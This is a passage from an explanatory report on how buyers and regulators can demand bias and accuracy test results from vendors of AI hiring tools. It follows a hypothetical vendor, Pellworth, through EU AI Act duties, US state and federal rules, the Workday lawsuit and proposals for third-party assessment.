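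For Pellworth, the testing clause might be: "Pellworth will repeat the bias test every six months and before each update, and will send the counts by job within ten working days. If any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's, Pellworth will investigate within 30 days. The customer may return to the previous version or suspend use without charge until the investigation ends."

The clause should lead to an investigation rather than automatic termination because small tests produce false alarms. Even if the tool's true selection rate were 40% for both women and men, a test with 100 of each would show a ratio of women's rate to men's below 0.8 about one time in ten.

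A missing test record is forgivable if Pellworth lets the chain run its own test, and a refusal to be tested is more tolerable if Pellworth has already shown good results from an independent tester. If Pellworth offers neither, the chain should decline to buy, because it would be rejecting thousands of applicants on trust. It should be more patient with a vendor that discloses a bad result and a plan to fix it, because punishing vendors for honesty would teach them to disclose less.

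### What to expect of a small vendor

Eight of the nine vendor staff in the FactSheet study worked at companies with 50 people or fewer, and one of those companies had a single employee. Companies this small can't reasonably pay for a large outside audit every year, employ a full-time red team or describe the training data of a model they license.

A vendor can keep a record of which version it tested and when, count successes and failures, and admit what it hasn't tested. The main expense is usually people's time rather than computing. If a recruiter needs five minutes to judge an application, 200 applications take about 17 hours. Having a second recruiter judge the same applications independently would bring the total to about 33 hours, which is less than one person's working week.

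Buyers can share the work of testing. The chain already has past applications and recruiters who can judge them, which a young company may lack. Several customers could also agree on one set of questions, so that Pellworth runs each test once instead of filling in ten different forms. Each customer would still need results for its own jobs.

A vendor's size is a poor guide to how much it will disclose. In Wan and colleagues' index, the startups Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66, while Google scored 41. The amount of testing should depend mainly on how much harm the product could do. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), which describes a UK framework for public bodies, also supports "proportionate assurance". A page of test results is probably enough for a two-person company whose tool suggests titles for job adverts. But if the company sells a tool that rejects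 applicants, they need as much protection as they would from a large vendor's tool. The company may have to start with one customer and one type of job, and have a recruiter read every rejected application until it has enough results to justify expanding.

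## What laws, standards and auditors require

Pellworth risks only a sale if it leaves the supermarket chain's questionnaire blank, but ignoring a legal duty would have worse consequences. However, as of December 2026, some of the most demanding duties haven't taken effect, and under several, test results go to a regulator rather than the buyer.

In this table, "high-risk" is the EU AI Act's term for uses of AI that can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

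| Rule | Document | Must it contain test results? | Who may see it | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | Yes, including results by group | Authorities | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Instructions for use | Yes, in summary | Buyers | No; same dates |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model documentation | Yes | Authorities, on request | Yes |
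| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Information for companies building on the model | Not specifically | Those companies | Yes |
| Colorado law on automated decisions | Documentation of uses and limits | Not specifically | Buyers | No; from January 2027 |
| California employment rules | Records of automated decisions | No, but results can matter in a lawsuit | State regulator and courts | Yes |
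| US federal purchasing rules | Agency's tests and impact assessment | Yes, for high-impact uses | Mainly the agency | Yes |
| US credit law | Reasons for refusal | No | The refused applicant | Yes |
| US bank model-risk guidance | Validation records | Yes, but the guidance isn't binding | Bank examiners | Yes |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Summary of a yearly bias audit | Yes | Anyone | Yes |
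| UK data protection audits | Test plans and outputs | Yes, if the regulator asks | The regulator | Yes |

### The EU's technical documentation for high-risk systems

If Pellworth sells its tool in the EU, it will have to write technical documentation, wherever its offices are. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which include the version, what the system is designed to optimise for, the test data and procedures, and the metrics for accuracy and "potentially discriminatory impacts". Pellworth must attach its test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also give the system's accuracy for particular groups and explain why its metrics are appropriate.

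This comes close to a complete test record. Because Pellworth must include all the reports, it couldn't lawfully include only the best of ten tests. But Annex IV doesn't specifically require vendors to report the uncertainty in a result. It also requires them to describe how people will interpret the outputs, but not to provide evidence that the system's explanations are accurate.

The chain has no right to see this file. Under the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Pellworth must keep the file for ten years and give it to an authority that makes a reasoned request. The authority must keep it confidential. A national equality body investigating age discrimination could get the file through the market surveillance authority.

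Buyers get instructions for use instead. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to state the accuracy the vendor has tested, the metrics used, and any known circumstances that could change the result. They must include performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". That is probably appropriate for almost any hiring tool, but the chain should require the figures in its contract rather than rely on Pellworth's reading of "when appropriate".

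### What the EU postponed

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that would assess and supervise companies were behind schedule.

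National authorities received enforcement powers in August 2026, although Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that each authority can use them only once its government has set it up. The authorities can't yet penalise Pellworth for having no technical documentation.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If Pellworth starts selling version 5 in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, it could keep selling that version to supermarkets without the file. Pellworth's lawyers and the authorities may disagree about whether a new licensed model would count as a significant design change.

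Article 4a, a part of the Omnibus that already applies, lets companies use data on race, religion and health to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. This is helpful because companies sometimes cite privacy law's restrictions on such data to explain missing bias results. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. The ban on sharing could make it awkward to hire an outside auditor, who might have to work from counts that Pellworth prepares.

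The chain will have its own duties, such as monitoring the tool and telling workers' representatives before using it on staff. If the chain puts its own name on Pellworth's tool, the Act will treat the chain as the provider, and the chain will have to give the authorities the technical documentation.

### What model developers must tell companies like Pellworth

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the one Pellworth licenses, have applied since August 2025. Models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model and what their evaluations found, and to give this to the authorities on request. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", the European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies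 and results.

Pellworth is entitled to much less. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that companies building on a model must receive. It includes the intended tasks, the usage policy, the architecture, the licence and the kinds of data used, but no evaluation results. Article 53 also requires the information to give these companies a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. Pellworth could argue that this requires some evaluation results, and a developer could reply that a paragraph of description is enough.

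Pellworth will have a stronger position from December 2027, when the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must have a written agreement on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. Under a change made by the Omnibus, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. Pellworth would be wise to ask for such terms when it next renews its licence.

### Standards, and who decides what is fair

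The Act describes required outcomes in general terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and cited in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The EU cited the first standard on 14 October 2026. That standard covers quality management, so it concerns how a company organises its work, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

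A draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment the same month. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what a vendor would have to do:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. Choose a fairness metric for each risk and justify it.
3. Set the tolerated error before testing.
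4. Record all this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

With the steps in this order, Pellworth would have to decide which impact ratio should count, the one for warehouse jobs or the one for all jobs combined, before seeing either. The draft also requires the vendor to prove that the system is acceptable.

The draft requires tests of the data and the system's outputs but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes, which is its main weakness. Pymetrics checked its models before use, but the gaps in particular jobs appeared among real applicants. A vendor could meet the draft's requirements and miss the same problem.

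Napolitano objects that companies would still choose what counts as fair, and that the people affected would have no right to know what the companies chose. Her main example is Facebook, which in France showed job adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and job adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta argued that its algorithm was finding the people most interested. French and Dutch equality bodies found discrimination, but only after the campaign group Global Witness had investigated.

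The objection is right about secrecy but less persuasive about letting vendors choose their metric. Fairness metrics conflict, so a single metric imposed on every product would be badly wrong for some of them. A bank might reasonably care most about whether a score means the same thing for everyone, while a first screening of job applicants should probably avoid rejecting suitable people. It matters more whether anyone can challenge a weak justification for the choice. Authorities will be able to, but they may not read a given file until someone complains, and applicants can't complain about a threshold they have never seen. Pellworth could publish its metric, its tolerance and the groups it tested without revealing how the software works, and the final standard would be much better if it required this.

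Most vendors of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit will also assess their own compliance, with no outside audit before release. Some can declare that their system isn't high-risk, but the Act doesn't allow this for tools that profile people, as Pellworth's does.

### State and federal rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the technical documentation. Colorado came closest with a 2024 law that would have required developers to document how they had evaluated a system for discrimination, and employers to assess its impact. The state postponed that law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new law requires developers to give buyers information on intended uses, training data and known limits. It also lets people who receive an adverse decision get an explanation and ask for human review,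 but it drops the impact assessments.

Employment rules from California's civil rights regulator, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. The rules don't require a bias test, but in a discrimination case the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the test was, what it found and what the employer did about it. This gives the chain a reason to want actual test results, since a statement that Pellworth "tests regularly" would do little for the chain's defence. From January 2027, separate California privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions. These rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, which leaves employers some room to argue that they aren't covered.

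Federal agencies must themselves test "high-impact" AI before using it and write an impact assessment, under a memorandum from the White House budget office (M-25-21, April 2025). An agency that can't see a vendor's code can test the system by sending it questions and recording the answers. A December 2025 memorandum on buying language models (M-26-04) requires agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy and a model, system or data card. That memorandum is mainly about factual accuracy and ideological neutrality, although its title refers to "unbiased AI", so a vendor that satisfies it may never have compared results for women and men.

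American credit law is older and in one respect stricter. A lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" isn't enough, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. In effect the law requires faithful explanations, but it doesn't require lenders to keep test results showing that their explanations are faithful. A bank that buys a scoring tool should therefore ask for deletion tests like those described for Pellworth's assistant.

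Bank regulators have long expected more than the law requires. Their 2011 guidance advised banks to have someone other than the developers check each model, including models bought from vendors. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a shorter version that ties the amount of checking more closely to a model's risk. The new guidance isn't binding and leaves out generative AI, so a bank that buys a chat assistant can't rely on it for a list of tests.

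### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor's liability

Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday's defence was that its customers make the hiring decisions.

The judge didn't accept that as a reason to end the case. HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports her ruling that federal anti-discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer, because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves. The July 2024 ruling rested on the idea that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she also let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. When HCAMag wrote about the case in 2026, she was still considering whether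 Workday could be liable under California law.

None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software discriminated, but they make it risky for a vendor to assume that only its customers can be sued. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over test records that it would never show a buyer. Employers can still be sued too. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers behind the pymetrics study, told HCAMag that the legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". That seems too strong after the Workday ruling, but the chain would be sensible to plan on it.

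### What the FTC demanded in 2026

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

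A subpoena is part of an investigation and doesn't mean that a company broke the law. It is also a poor substitute for a duty to test, because the FTC can only collect results that already exist. The order against IntelliVision goes further by requiring the company to create records. Buyers may learn little from the new demands unless the FTC brings a case or publishes what it finds.

### What the UK regulator asks to see

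The UK has no general AI law like the EU's, but its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audits organisations that use AI on personal data. The ICO's evidence list includes policies, job descriptions and training materials. It also includes plans and results of accuracy tests, plans and reported outcomes of bias tests, and reports on tests of human review.

The regulator's list also includes the outputs of accuracy and bias testing "provided as part of procurement process". If the regulator audited the chain, a copy of Pellworth's brochure would be weak evidence of that testing. The regulator also asks for evidence of documented trade-off decisions, which could include why Pellworth chose one fairness metric over another.

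The ICO lists the evidence it requests but sets no pass mark. An organisation could submit a bias report showing an impact ratio of 0.6 and still have supplied what the ICO asked for. But the regulator would know about the gap between groups and could ask what the organisation had done about it.

### Who does the testing

A vendor can test its own product or commission an outsider to test it. Independent testers take no money from the vendor and can publish without its permission.

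| | Internal | Commissioned | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything | Whatever the contract allows | Often only what any customer can use |
| Funding | Vendor | Usually the vendor | Government, university, charity or buyer |
| Control over publication | Vendor | Depends on the contract | Tester |
| Competence | Knows the product well, but shares its makers' blind spots | Varies widely | Varies widely, and may know little about the product |

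The people who can see the most usually depend on the vendor, so greater access tends to mean less independence. Some real cases also don't fit neatly into one column. University researchers took part in both studies of pymetrics, but the company paid for the first and helped write it, while it couldn't change the findings of the second. The chain would have to read the agreements behind such studies to learn how free the researchers were.

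"Third-party tested" can also mean different things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some outside assessors use a different method to test a developer's safety conclusions, while others supply expertise or extra staff for the developer's own assessment. Both are useful, but a buyer shouldn't treat help with the developer's own assessment as an independent check.

A tester that depends on a vendor for income is less free to criticize it. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, the writer says that Redwood Research, a safety research group, isn't very dependent on official relationships with AI developers, so losing them would be unpleasant but survivable. A small firm that gets half its income from one vendor is in a much weaker position. The chain can ask an auditor what share of its income comes from Pellworth and whether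 it also sells Pellworth advice.

An auditor's competence is harder to check. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, the checking of AI systems, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Some of New York's auditors produced applicants' scores with a random-number function, which suggests that being called an auditor guarantees very little. A shared method would help. Kim and colleagues give assessors interview questions for each person responsible for a system, and a scoring guide for both the development process and the results. An assessor still needs to know enough statistics to notice when a sample is too small. Before hiring an assessor, the chain could ask for a past report on a product that failed.

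### The 2026 proposals for outside assessment

American lawmakers made several proposals in 2026 to license or regulate outside assessors. On 4 June, members of the House of Representatives released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) describes the bill as still under deliberation. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to get a form of outside audit. A federal centre for AI standards would license and oversee the "independent verification organisations" that carry out these audits.

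States had their own versions:

- In California, two legislators announced in June that they were amending their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to work together on standards for outside assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).
- The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 11636* (2026), introduced in July, would have outsiders verify whether developers comply with transparency and safety requirements.
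- The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of outside assessment, including whether licensing would be feasible, with a report due by 1 November.

The federal draft and the New York bill concern developers of advanced models, so they wouldn't lead to a test of Pellworth's hiring tool. Virginia's study covers applications as well as models.

The proposals also differ in what happens after a bad result. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares them, though Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for this kind of assessment. Under the federal draft, attorneys general could ask a court to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or deter such a release, while OpenAI would give the government a more advisory role. Fathom wants assessors to examine the models with their own tools rather than only check a company's paperwork,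 which would avoid the main weakness of a management certificate.

Supporters of third-party assessment argue that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest and notice different things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts both points but warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build. Licensing assessors can't fix that, and if the available tests are poor, it will give poor results more authority.

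Small vendors can fairly object to the cost of audits. A $40,000 audit would take 4% of a company's revenue if it earns $1 million a year, but 0.004% if it earns $1 billion. Strict rules could therefore leave the market to large companies. To reduce the burden, ten customers could split the cost of one audit at $4,000 each, and a law could require less of products that can do little harm.

Companies also worry that an assessor might leak a trade secret or a working attack. But the need for secrecy is partly a reason for outside assessment, because when the public can't see the evidence, a trusted outsider with access under a confidentiality agreement may be the only check on the company's account. The assessor should still be free to publish the method, the counts and the conclusion, so that the vendor can't suppress unfavorable conclusions.

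The most serious problem seems to be capture, where assessors come to serve the companies they assess. A vendor that chooses and pays its assessor can look for a lenient one. Suppose a borderline product has a 50% chance of passing with any one assessor. If Pellworth quietly tries three and their judgments are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.5³). The certificate would look the same as one earned at the first attempt. A register of every assessment a vendor starts, including those it abandons, would reveal the repeated attempts.

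The quality of testing matters more if passing brings legal protection. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a model promoted by Fathom in which companies that volunteer for testing and show that they meet safety standards would receive some immunity from lawsuits. Immunity would encourage vendors to take part, but if the assessor had checked only overall selection rates and missed a large gap in warehouse jobs, the applicants harmed by it might find it harder to sue. Many published hiring audits had serious faults, so it seems too early to offer vendors immunity for passing.

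An assessor is less likely to favor the vendor if someone else picks the assessor. The EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts and auditors for the systems it supervises, and can order companies to give access to those systems. The chain could do something similar on a small scale by choosing and paying an auditor itself, under a contract that requires Pellworth to cooperate.
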